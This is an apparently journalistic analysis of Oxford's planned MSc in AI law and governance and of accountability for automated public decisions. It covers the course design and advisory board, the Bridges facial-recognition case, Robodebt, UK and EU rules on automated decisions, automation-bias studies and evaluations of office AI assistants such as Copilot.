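A run of 100 letters without a dangerous error doesn't show that the tool is safe. If it gave a late deadline for 3% of letters, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 100 without making that mistake (0.97^100 is roughly 0.05). At 60 letters a week, a 3% error rate would mislead more than 90 people a year. The team would need a much bigger test to rule this out, and many more months to find out whether more people appeal and win. An honest final presentation would admit both limits. In their reflection,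 the students might also ask whether the leaflet would have done nearly as well.

Oxford has not said how large the teams will be, how many months the project will last, or whether charities and public bodies will bring problems to the students. The last point matters a good deal because, in the example, the charity's notes stopped the team from building the wrong thing. A team without such records could easily have gone ahead with the chatbot.

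### How much computing a year can teach

Oxford lists ten things that students should be able to do by the end of the course. They divide roughly as follows.

| Type of outcome | What students should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Analysis | Combine legal, political, governance and technical perspectives; evaluate approaches to governing AI; compare these approaches across countries; analyse the political economy of AI; assess its benefits, risks and governance problems in different settings |
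| Technical work | Use computing and data to study questions in law and politics, and judge the technical and ethical consequences of doing so; make a start on building practical tools |
| Working with other people | Work in teams that mix disciplines and professions; design with users, improving a product over several versions; explain complex ideas to academic, professional, public and client audiences |

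Half of the outcomes are analytical and only two are technical. The more ambitious of the two is only that students should "begin to develop" tools.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the modesty is right. British universities usually reckon on ten hours of study per credit, so a 180-credit master's degree takes about 1,800 hours. Oxford has not published how it will divide the year. If the computing stream took a quarter of the time, each student would spend 450 hours on it, including reading and practical work. A three-year computer science degree takes 3,600 hours by the same reckoning, eight times as many.

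In 450 hours, a hard-working beginner can probably learn to write short programs, clean a dataset, run a standard machine-learning method and check the results on unseen cases. She could also connect an existing language model to a collection of letters, as the team in the example did. She would not be ready to take charge of a system that thousands of people depend on, or to look for security flaws in a complicated one without help.

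Language models can now write most of the code for a small project, so beginners can build far more than they could a few years ago. This makes testing more important, because a program can run smoothly and still give people the wrong deadline. Perhaps the students who learn to distrust their own product will do best, and somebody with legal training may be quite good at that.

Oxford says it wants to give students enough technical confidence and shared vocabulary to work with computer scientists, without turning every student into one. A year seems long enough for that, but confidence is an odd goal by itself, because a graduate who has trained one small model may overestimate her ability to judge a large one. Students with computing degrees may already know much of the material in the stream, and Oxford has not said whether it will teach beginners and experienced programmers separately.

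### Electives, teaching and assessment

Students will choose their electives from courses that the two departments approve each year. Some courses will have entry requirements, and the Faculty of Law may close some of its electives to people who haven't studied law before.

This qualifies the promise that students need no law degree. A former data analyst might join the MSc to learn how courts review government decisions, and find that the advanced course on the subject is open only to lawyers. Anyone applying for a particular elective may want to ask about it first. There is also no mention of electives from the Department of Computer Science. A student who discovers in the first term that she enjoys programming may have no further programming course to take, unless the departments open the Law and Computer Science course to MSc students, which they haven't said they will.

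Oxford expects to teach through lectures, seminars, small-group tutorials, supervised computing labs and project work. It says assessment will cover legal and policy analysis, technical understanding, practical application, teamwork and reflection, but had not published the details by 10 September 2026.

Teamwork is the hardest of these to mark. The Law and Computer Science course avoided the problem by grading students on individual essays. If the MSc gives everyone in a team the same mark, a student who did very little may get a distinction because of somebody else's code. If tutors mark each student separately, students have a reason to guard their own part of the work, and one who spent a week explaining the appeal rules to the programmers may get no credit for it. Tutors could combine a shared mark with the individual reflection that students already have to write as the last stage of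 the project, but an examiner would then have to decide how far to believe six students' accounts of who did what.

The course page also doesn't mention a dissertation. This may suit a civil servant, who is more likely to work in a team than to write 15,000 words alone. It could be a disadvantage for students who want to go on to a doctorate, for whom Oxford also designed the course. Doctoral supervisors want evidence that an applicant can do independent research, and a group project provides less of it. These students may want to find out whether any part of the assessment lets them write a long piece alone.

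### Applying and paying

The MSc will be open to people with strong academic results in any of a wide range of subjects. Applicants will have to show a clear interest in AI, law and governance and a willingness to work across disciplines and in groups. Experience with data or in a relevant profession may help, but Oxford does not expect to require it.

The departments may find it difficult to keep entry this open and also form "balanced" teams. Oxford has not said how many places there will be, but suppose the course takes 30 students and puts them in five teams of six. If each team needs two people who can already program, the committee has to admit ten of them. If 25 of the 30 best applicants are lawyers, it can't simply admit those 30. It would have to give some weight to computing experience, which would then matter more than the word "desirable" suggests. Alternatively, it could accept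 teams with few programmers and rely on the computing stream and language models to make up the difference.

The course has no part-time or online version, so a lawyer or regulator who wants to take it has to leave work for a year or persuade an employer to release her.

Oxford announced the degree on 6 August without giving its fees. The day before, it had said it would publish them shortly. By 10 September it had set the fees for 2027–28 at £34,850 for home students and £52,630 for overseas students, who will pay about 50% more. These figures do not include rent and food for a year in Oxford.

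Anyone thinking of applying needed to know several other things that Oxford had not yet published on 10 September:

- the deadlines and the documents that applicants must send
- the final entry requirements, including those for English
- the list of electives
- scholarships and other funding
- living costs and any further course fees

Oxford planned to put the official requirements on its graduate admissions website and asked people to register for updates in the meantime. The departments had said on 6 August that applications would open "soon". According to Oxford University's *Sign up to receive emails about entry in 2027-28*, the University would start emailing prospective graduate students in September, tell them when applications opened, and then email them monthly while it was accepting applications. These emails cover graduate study in general, so they don't establish when applications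 for the MSc would open.

The missing information about scholarships probably matters most to the people DPIR wants to attract. A large law firm can pay for an employee's year in Oxford more easily than a charity or small regulator can. If there are few scholarships, more of the class may go on to advise AI companies than to regulate them.

### Who will run the course

The committee that Law and DPIR share equally will be responsible for admissions, teaching, assessment, student support, the quality of the course and its future development. Student representatives will contribute to its work. Oxford has not said what happens if the two departments disagree, for example about whether to admit an applicant who programs well but writes poor essays. It mentions no seats for computer scientists.

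A board of ten people will advise on "general policy and direction" and help publicise the course outside Oxford. Its chair is Richard Susskind, information technology adviser to the Lord Chief Justice, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales. He has written several books about AI and the future of legal work.

Three of the other members have worked in courts, regulation or public policy. Sir Ernest Ryder was Senior President of Tribunals, the judge in charge of the bodies that hear appeals like those in the benefits example. Julia Black is a professor of law and regulation and a non-executive director of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain. Sofia Adams-Bhatti has worked for the United Nations, the Law Society and several British regulators, and has published a report on AI in the justice system with the human rights organisation JUSTICE.

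Four members work in business. Shruti Ajitsaria heads Fuse, through which the law firm A&O Shearman has worked with more than 60 technology companies. Ruth Ward spent four years at the Government Legal Department before Ashurst, another international law firm, hired her to run its knowledge and expertise work. Connor Griffin works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, which builds some of the most advanced AI models. The fourth is the founder of Starling Trust Sciences, which develops AI products that analyse the culture of businesses and institutions.

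The remaining two, Tom Melham and Stuart Hopper, come from the Law and Computer Science course. Melham helped set up its practical projects. Hopper, a lawyer with 30 years' experience, set up its group of industry mentors, according to Oxford University's *Stuart Hopper*.

Oxford calls the board external, but half of its members have posts at the University. Black and Ryder each head a college, Melham is a professor, Susskind is a visiting professor and Hopper is a visiting lecturer. Ajitsaria and Ward took part in the "Unlocking" project, to which Oxford University Innovation traces the MSc. The published biographies of the other three members, Griffin, Adams-Bhatti and the founder of Starling, mention no post at Oxford or role in the project.

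### Could industry tilt the course?

An employee of Google DeepMind is advising on how to train the people who may one day regulate the company. The law firms have an interest too, because AI companies and the businesses that buy from them are potential clients. A board like this might steer the course towards helping companies comply with rules, and away from asking whether the rules are strict enough or whether some products should be sold at all.

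The formal arrangements limit companies' influence to some extent. The board can advise, but the committee decides what to teach, whom to admit and how to mark students. The four board members who work in business are a minority, and two of them work for law firms. Oxford also does not mention any company funding for the degree, which matters because money is the most obvious way for a company to influence a university. A company that funds a professor's post can decline to renew the funding, and the professor will know this without being told. A university risks little by ignoring an adviser who provides no funding.

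There is also a good reason to have such people on the board. AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders learn late or never, and a regulator who has never talked to anyone inside one will be easier to mislead. Griffin, who came to DeepMind from the Economist Intelligence Unit, is a policy specialist, so he can tell the directors how companies respond to regulation in practice. The committee can discount his views on how much regulation there should be.

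But a vote on the committee protects the course only against advice that its members recognise as biased. Much influence comes earlier, when people decide which problems are worth discussing. Oxford says the board's insights will help students test their ideas against "real-world priorities", and law firms and technology companies have different priorities from benefit claimants. If a mentor from a law firm had joined the team in the example, she might have pointed out that the charity's clients can't pay for a tool, but companies would pay for one that checks their contracts. Her advice would be honest and nobody on the committee would have reason to object, but after a few years of such advice most of the projects might be about contracts.

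The mentors probably deserve more attention than the board. They will support students while the projects take shape, and some may work for firms where the students hope to find jobs. The board advises on general policy and will have much less to do with any one student.

The board also has gaps that have little to do with AI companies. Oxford describes none of its ten members as a political scientist, though politics is half of the partnership. The published biographies list no current post with an organisation that represents tenants, claimants or workers, the people about whom software makes decisions. Seven of the ten either hold Oxford posts or helped with the work that led to the degree, so they may be too sympathetic to it to say that part of it isn't working. On the published facts, this looks like a more likely weakness than capture by industry.

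Oxford could address most of these worries with little effort. It has not said how long board members will serve, whether it will pay them, or whether they must declare their interests. It could publish those terms along with the board's advice, add a member or two from organisations like the charity in the example, and recruit some of the Capstone mentors from them too.

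## Accountability: who answers when a public body decides with AI

Oxford has not published a reading list for the MSc, so the cases here illustrate the question of accountability and are not a syllabus.

Suppose the council upholds its refusal to house the family its software ranked 640th. The family can ask a court for judicial review. If the council broke the legal rules for making such decisions, the judge can cancel the refusal and make the council decide again, but she will not decide whether the family deserves a home. The council may refuse them again, provided it does so lawfully.

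English judges developed most of these rules for human officials, some before computers existed. In *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (2021), Williams examines how they would work for software and finds several hard to apply.

### Old rules and new software

Public bodies in England do not have to give reasons for every decision, but a person who faces serious consequences must usually learn enough of the case against them to answer it. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a prisoner had to know the substance of the case, and that general remarks about his behaviour or risk were too vague. If a council can only report a score, the family has even less information to respond to.

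Teachers in Houston, Texas, had a similar complaint. They could lose their jobs over performance scores from a private company's algorithm and had no way to check the calculation. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their case to go to trial. The school district then settled and stopped using the scores.

An official must also consider everything relevant to a decision and nothing irrelevant. The standard example of an irrelevant factor, from a 1948 case, is a teacher's red hair. Machine learning fits this rule badly because a model uses whatever correlated with the outcome in past cases, whether or not it helped cause it. Williams cites a marketing analysis of survey data that found HP Sauce was the top brand among people who voted to leave the European Union in 2016. If an official had to work out how a person had voted, a model might use the fact that they bought HP Sauce. Even if the model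 predicted votes better than the official did, a lawyer would object that buying sauce is not a proper reason for a public decision.

When Parliament gives a council the power to make a decision, the council may not hand that decision to somebody else, or follow a policy so rigidly that it refuses to consider an unusual case. English courts have accepted the formulas that councils use to allocate money for disabled people's care, partly because the result was only a starting point. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin similarly ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a reoffending score from a private company's program, but could not let it determine the sentence. In the housing case, the officer offers homes to whoever is at the top of the list, so the family could argue that nobody at the council decided anything.

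Bias causes another difficulty, because lawyers and programmers use the word differently. To a programmer, a biased system makes more mistakes about some groups than others. In judicial review, bias usually means that the decision-maker has an interest in the result, like an official whose brother is on the same waiting list. Software has no such interest, so a family who suspects the programmer's kind of bias will probably do better with the Equality Act 2010. Its public sector equality duty requires public bodies to give proper thought to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality. The court decided part of the leading British case on this duty.

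### Police cameras in Cardiff

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 events between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras on vans and poles filmed people as they passed. The software measured each face, compared it with photographs on a watchlist of several hundred people, and calculated a similarity score. If the score passed a threshold, which the police could adjust, an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether to send colleagues to speak to the person. If there was no match, the software deleted the face at once. The police may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people the police had no interest in.

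Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on any watchlist, said the cameras had filmed him twice. On 21 December 2017 he was on a busy shopping street in Cardiff, a few feet from a police van. The watchlists that day included every person suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests. In March 2018 Bridges was near a defence exhibition where the cameras identified someone who had made a bomb threat at the previous year's event.

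Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019 and appealed on five grounds. The Court of Appeal unanimously accepted three of them in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

His first successful ground was the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. A state may interfere with that right only under rules clear enough to keep officials from acting on a whim. The judges found that the rules didn't make clear who could go on a watchlist or where the police could put the cameras. One police document allowed the force to add people "where intelligence is required", which could mean anybody. Another dealt with location only by describing the kinds of event where the police had tried the system so far.

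Bridges also argued that the scanning was out of proportion to its benefits, but lost on that point. His lawyer wanted the judges to count the effect on everybody who had walked past. They replied that Bridges had challenged two particular deployments, and that the effect on him was minor while the potential benefits were great. It is therefore hard to challenge a very small intrusion on each of half a million people with a case based on the experience of one of them.

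Two grounds concerned paperwork. The police's assessment of the privacy risks was deficient because they had assumed they were not infringing the right to private life, and the court found that they were. The second ground concerned a policy document required by the Data Protection Act 2018. The judges declined to rule on it because both deployments happened before that Act came into force.

The fifth ground, the equality duty, is the most relevant to software. A police officer had examined 290 alerts from about a year of deployments, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. Alerts were false 82% of the time for women and 66% for men, though many of the false alerts for women involved two watchlist faces with such ordinary features that they kept matching other people. "White north European" people made up 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones. The officer concluded that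 there was no sign of bias.

The judges were not satisfied, because nobody knew the race of the people who had walked past without setting off an alert. On the officer's percentages, about 205 of the false alerts were for white people and three were for everyone else. Those numbers are consistent with a higher rate of false alerts for either group. If 100,000 people had passed the cameras and 500 of them were not white, the software would have wrongly flagged 0.6% of that group and 0.2% of white people. If 10,000 were not white, it would have wrongly flagged 0.03% of them and still about 0.2% of white people.

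The police couldn't find out from the training data either, because the manufacturer kept the details secret. The Court of Appeal thought the secrecy might be commercially understandable, but said it did not excuse the force from its own duty to take reasonable steps to find out. The force had broken the law by failing to check, though the judges did not find that the software was biased.

South Wales Police also relied on the officer who reviewed each match. The High Court had called this an important failsafe. The appeal judges answered that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying strangers, and that the force could not learn from checks on individual matches whether the software treated some groups worse.

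This accountability was limited. A court had demanded an explanation and found it inadequate, but the only consequence was a declaration, a formal statement that the force had acted unlawfully. Both sides had agreed that nothing more was needed. The force could write better rules, test its software and continue using it.

### How much must the old rules change?

Williams, who now co-directs the MSc, published her article the year after the ruling. It is the best guide to her thinking on accountability. She expects people to challenge automated decisions more often under the older judge-made rules, and argues that courts will need to make these rules more precise and learn a good deal about technology to apply them.

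Her main example is about what it means for a system to be accurate. She imagines software that looks for suns in a set of 14 pictures of suns and nine of lightning bolts. The software labels seven pictures as suns and is right about four of them.

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How many of the 14 suns did it find? | 4 (29%) |
| Specificity | How many of the nine bolts did it reject? | 6 (67%) |
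| Precision | How many of the seven it called suns were suns? | 4 (57%) |
| Negative predictive value | How many of the 16 it rejected were bolts? | 6 (38%) |
| Accuracy | How many of all 23 did it get right? | 10 (43%) |

Suppose a law requires a council to help anyone who is homeless, and the council uses software to decide who is. Courts normally let a public body apply a vague word like "homeless" in its own way as long as the result is reasonable. But a system may look reasonable by one measure and very poor by another. If turning away a homeless family is worse than helping somebody who doesn't qualify, the most important measure is sensitivity, the share of homeless people the system correctly identifies. At present, a programmer at the software company may well choose the measure, and will regard the choice as technical. Williams wants public bodies to make such choices themselves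 and courts to examine them more closely than they usually examine an official's judgement.

She gives two reasons for being stricter with software than with people. One flawed system may decide far more cases than any one official, so it can harm more people even if its error rate is lower. Bias in software is also easier to measure and correct than prejudice in a person, so she thinks there is a greater duty to do both. She accepts that automation may sometimes make decisions more open. A council that writes a points system has to spell out criteria that an experienced officer might apply without putting them into words.

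Williams also thinks it is unrealistic to expect every police force to obtain a manufacturer's secret data. She suggests that an independent body could examine the data in confidence and give a quality mark to software that passes.

Marion Oswald argues in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* (2018) that old law can guide officials if courts interpret it for the new setting. She put more trust in the existing rules than Williams later did, but the difference is one of degree, since Williams also starts from those rules.

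*Bridges* partly supports each of them. The judges needed no new doctrine to ask who could be on a watchlist or whether the force had tested for bias. But they decided the case on human rights, data protection and equality legislation, and hardly touched the older rules both authors discuss. They said it was not their role to choose between the two sides' technical witnesses, but Williams points out that they then did something very similar, and doubts they could have given useful guidance otherwise.

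Her proposal is also limited in practice, because a judge has to wait for somebody to sue and then hears only the arguments the parties make. The independent body might do more good than better judicial review, because it could test software before a council bought it.

### Robodebt: a simple sum and 433,000 people

The worst failure of automated government in a country with a similar legal system involved no machine learning. From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) dates the earliest supposed overpayments to the 2010–11 financial year.

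The department knew from tax records what each person had earned over a year, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The scheme estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the annual figure evenly across the year, a method called income averaging.

An invented example with simplified rules shows what goes wrong. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for each dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then returns to her studies, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$500 in each.

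Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On that average, her benefit should have fallen by half of A$900, or A$450. This leaves her entitled to only A$50 for each fortnight she was studying and results in a calculated overpayment of A$450 × 13, or A$5,850, even though she owes nothing.

The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an academic who examined the method for the later inquiry, explains that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. People with irregular hours were also especially exposed. The method worked properly only for people with steady incomes, and people on benefits are more likely than most to be students or to work irregular hours.

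A person who received a letter could object, but might need payslips from years before. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, some people could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The government passed some of the debts to private collectors.

*Accountability and justice*, the report that called for a full public inquiry, estimated that the Australian government had wrongly claimed A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* later put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

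Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected income averaging many times, but each ruling applied only to the debt under appeal, and the government kept using the method for everyone else. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, around the time the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 it cancelled the debts and settled a class action, for A$1.2 billion according to The New Daily (2023).

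A Royal Commission, which can compel witnesses to give evidence, began investigating Robodebt in August 2022. It questioned two former prime ministers and several other former ministers. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a law blog post, reproduces the passage. In a sealed chapter, Holmes recommended that the authorities consider action against particular people. The Australian Public Service Commission investigated 16 current and former officials, and announced in September 2024 that 12 of them had broken its code of conduct, 97 times in total. It could not fine or demote officials who had already left.

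Robodebt suggests that transparency alone does not solve the problem of accountability. The calculation was easy to explain, and critics had explained it publicly by the end of 2016. For almost three years, nobody with the power to stop the scheme chose to do so. The tribunal did not need Williams's more sophisticated rules to see the mistake, but the system had no way to turn repeated individual rulings into an order that bound the department.

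### Registers, duties and a right to object

People can challenge an automated decision only if they know software was involved. The British government keeps a public register for this purpose, in which public bodies describe their algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In February 2024 it said all central government departments would have to use the standard. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that the register held only 33 records that January, although departments were using and testing far more systems. The register has grown since, but local councils do not have to contribute, so the family cannot count on finding their council's software there.

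The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has stricter rules for public bodies, though it does not bind an English council. It classes software used to decide who can receive essential public benefits as high-risk. A public body that uses such software must assess its likely effect on people's rights, register its use, keep records, put trained staff in charge of oversight, and tell the people affected, who also gain a right to an explanation. As passed, the Act applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026 and gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, so the 2026 date may no longer hold.

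Britain moved towards looser rules. Under the data protection law it inherited from the EU, people had a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by software. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that right. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, confirmed in its *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) that most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

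An organisation may now generally make such decisions by software if it provides the four safeguards in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Act. It must tell people about the decision and let them give their side, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result. The old restriction still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity. If the council's software took the child's asthma into account, the council would need a stronger legal basis than if it had used only the size of the flat.

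Public Law Project, a charity that helps people challenge government decisions, opposed the change. In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, it warned Parliament that the bill would remove an existing right for most decisions and miss a chance to improve the safeguards. The ICO has described the new arrangement as a right of challenge in place of a prohibition with exceptions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. That may suit people who know they have been wronged and have time to complain, but Robodebt suggests that many people on benefits will have neither the knowledge nor the time.

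The Act applies only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026, and Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) reported that a statutory code of practice should follow later in the year. Police forces have a parallel set of rules in the section of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making*, which let them withhold some of the safeguards, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation.

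### Better rules, more cameras

In April 2026 the High Court considered facial recognition again, this time in London. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, had passed police cameras near London Bridge in February 2024. The software matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024.

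The claimants lost *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) in the High Court. Two judges found that the Metropolitan Police had filled the gaps that led to the South Wales force's defeat. Its policy allows cameras in three situations: at crime hotspots and places linked to missing persons, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment after considering its effect on people's rights.

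The judges did not decide whether the technology works or treats everyone equally. Thompson and Carlo had not relied on the equality duty or argued that the policy was disproportionate, and the High Court refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness because they were not relevant to the legal point. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also notes that the narrow challenge left significant questions open. The ruling is something of a setback for Williams's argument. She expected judges to become more involved in technical evidence, but these two did not need it. News reports on the day of the ruling said that the claimants planned to appeal.

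By June the police were planning to put fixed cameras in the West End. During a six-month trial in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed such cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. Big Brother Watch wants Parliament to pass a law before the police go further. The two court cases produced clearer rules about who may use the cameras and where, but the police still decide whether to have them.

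On 6 October that autumn, the United Nations Human Rights Council adopted without a vote Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI and human rights. The resolution calls on states to consider human rights when they regulate AI, and to deal with the harm AI does. Its preamble calls for transparency, "meaningful human oversight" and effective remedies. Council resolutions are not binding law, so a judge could not use this one to overturn the family's refusal. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, law professor Yuval Shany welcomed the resolution but thought it fell short in several ways.

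### Does a human check work?

British, European and UN rule-makers all rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's councils with the law firm Shoosmiths, says this review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. After speaking to 30 employers about recruitment, the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*.

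Even a conscientious reviewer may do badly. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system used to screen passport applications. The software offered a short list of similar faces, and participants had to say which, if any, was the person in the photograph. They were wrong more than half the time when the faces were of adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained examiners did better by 20 percentage points. So training can help, but experience alone apparently doesn't.

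Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Human review is a poor safeguard if reviewers make mistakes mainly when the software does, because the review is there to catch the software's mistakes.

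Officials might behave differently from doctors. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 people, the last group all civil servants. In all three, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants showed no such tendency, but they took part soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful. The results are evidence against a special trust in algorithms, but they do not show that officials notice when an algorithm is wrong.

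A council could test how well its officers catch mistakes by mixing 50 files with known mistakes into their ordinary work. Suppose they caught 15. At that rate, officers would check and approve the refusals of seven in ten wrongly refused families. If a court still accepted the check as meaningful, the decisions would no longer count as solely automated, and those families would lose the 2025 Act's right to have a human look at their case.

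## Public benefit: how to tell whether AI improves a public service

A council could follow every rule on automated decisions and still use software that makes its housing service worse. A judge would look at how the council made its decisions, but assessing public benefit requires looking at what happened to the families who needed homes and the taxpayers who paid for the software.

The council first needs a comparison. If the average wait for a decision falls from 12 weeks to nine in the year after it buys the software, the reason may be that fewer families applied that year. The council would learn more by comparing its housing offices with similar ones that didn't have the software. It would learn most from a randomised trial, in which it chose by lot which offices got the software, because chance tends to even out differences between the two groups, including those nobody thought to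 measure.

The council also has to measure something the public cares about, such as how soon families get a safe home and whether the council gets the decision right. Robodebt would have looked like a success to anyone who counted only the debts each official raised. The cost has to include the licence, training, checking the software's work and correcting its mistakes. Finally, the council needs separate results for different groups, since the average can improve while results get worse for some of them.

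### Minutes saved and families helped

Most claims about office AI are about the time it saves. An invented example shows how saving a lot of time can leave the public no better off.

A council pays for ten licences for an AI assistant, which saves each of its ten housing officers 26 minutes a day, or nearly 22 hours a week in total. The officers now prepare 55 applications a week instead of 50. But every application then needs a medical assessment from the council's only nurse, who can do 40 a week. The council therefore still decides 40 cases a week, as it did before it bought the assistant, and the backlog awaiting assessment grows by 15 a week instead of ten.

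The assistant has saved time and raised the officers' output, but no family gets an answer sooner. If a manager used the 22 hours to take paperwork off the nurse, and she then completed 44 assessments, four more families a week would get an answer. The benefit would depend on the manager's decision as much as on the software. If the officers used the time to go home earlier, the council could fairly count that as a benefit to them, but it should not describe it as a faster service.

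### The British trials of an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a language-model assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Civil servants use it mainly to draft text and summarise meetings and emails. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial in which twelve government organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 staff from October to December 2024.

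The headline result was a saving of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. It came from a survey that 7,115 users answered near the end of the trial. They picked a range for their usual daily saving, and the analysts used each range's midpoint, counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. About 17% noticed no clear saving, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

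Nobody timed the work, and there was no comparison group. People are poor at guessing how long a task would have taken by another method, and those who liked Copilot may have been more likely to answer. The Government Digital Service also said it could not identify how staff spent the time they saved.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations, looked more closely at its own staff in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Analysts asked the holders of 1,000 licences to keep a diary for a week in November 2024. They received 300 usable diaries, 82% of them from people who had volunteered for the pilot. For each task, staff recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

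The analysts then made two sensible corrections. They counted time as lost when someone threw away what Copilot produced, or did a task only because they had Copilot. Generating an image appeared to save an hour and a half before the corrections, but showed a net loss of half an hour after them. Drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours.

They also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

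| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one good or bad worker could change the result in any row. Still, Copilot users finished the slides nearly eight minutes sooner but made far more mistakes, so a survey about time alone would have made Copilot look successful.

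The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, and the few colleagues without licences whom it interviewed had noticed no improvement. The two studies' figures for time saved are remarkably close, though newspaper readers could easily have concluded that one arm of government had found that Copilot worked and another that it didn't. Multiplying the department's corrected saving for each kind of task by the number of times staff recorded that task gives a little over 600 hours for 300 people in a week, or roughly 25 minutes each per working day. The studies seem to disagree because the department also looked at what staff had achieved with the time saved. It did so only briefly, since productivity was not one of its main aims and it collected little data on it. It left value for money to a separate assessment.

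A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), added a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 similar staff without it, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Users also rated their job satisfaction about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

The 19-minute figure is the average of separate estimates for eight kinds of task, from nine minutes for meetings to 26 for finding information. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes, yet only 30% of users thought Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. The average was only 11 minutes before the researchers adjusted for people's interest in AI. They suggest that enthusiasts would spend longer on these tasks without Copilot. That is possible, but the researchers asked people about their earlier interest after they had used Copilot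 for months, which may have changed how they remembered it.

The Department for Work and Pensions' study of Copilot was not a randomised trial, because managers and colleagues had a say in who got a licence. It is still the best British evidence that office staff save some time with Copilot. But it provides no evidence about benefit claimants, because it left out the frontline staff who deal with them, such as those in Jobcentres.

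A trial in Turkey shows why it is worth measuring the effects on the people a service is for. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes how researchers randomly gave some of 193 teachers in a chain of private schools an assistant based on ChatGPT, which they used mostly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. After ten weeks, their students found lessons less interesting and enjoyable than other students did. Average external exam results did not change overall, but fell in classes whose teachers had previously been getting weaker results. A survey of the teachers would have missed this harm to students. The other teachers were free to use their own AI tools, so the trial tested one assistant, not AI in general.

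### Four trials of AI tutors

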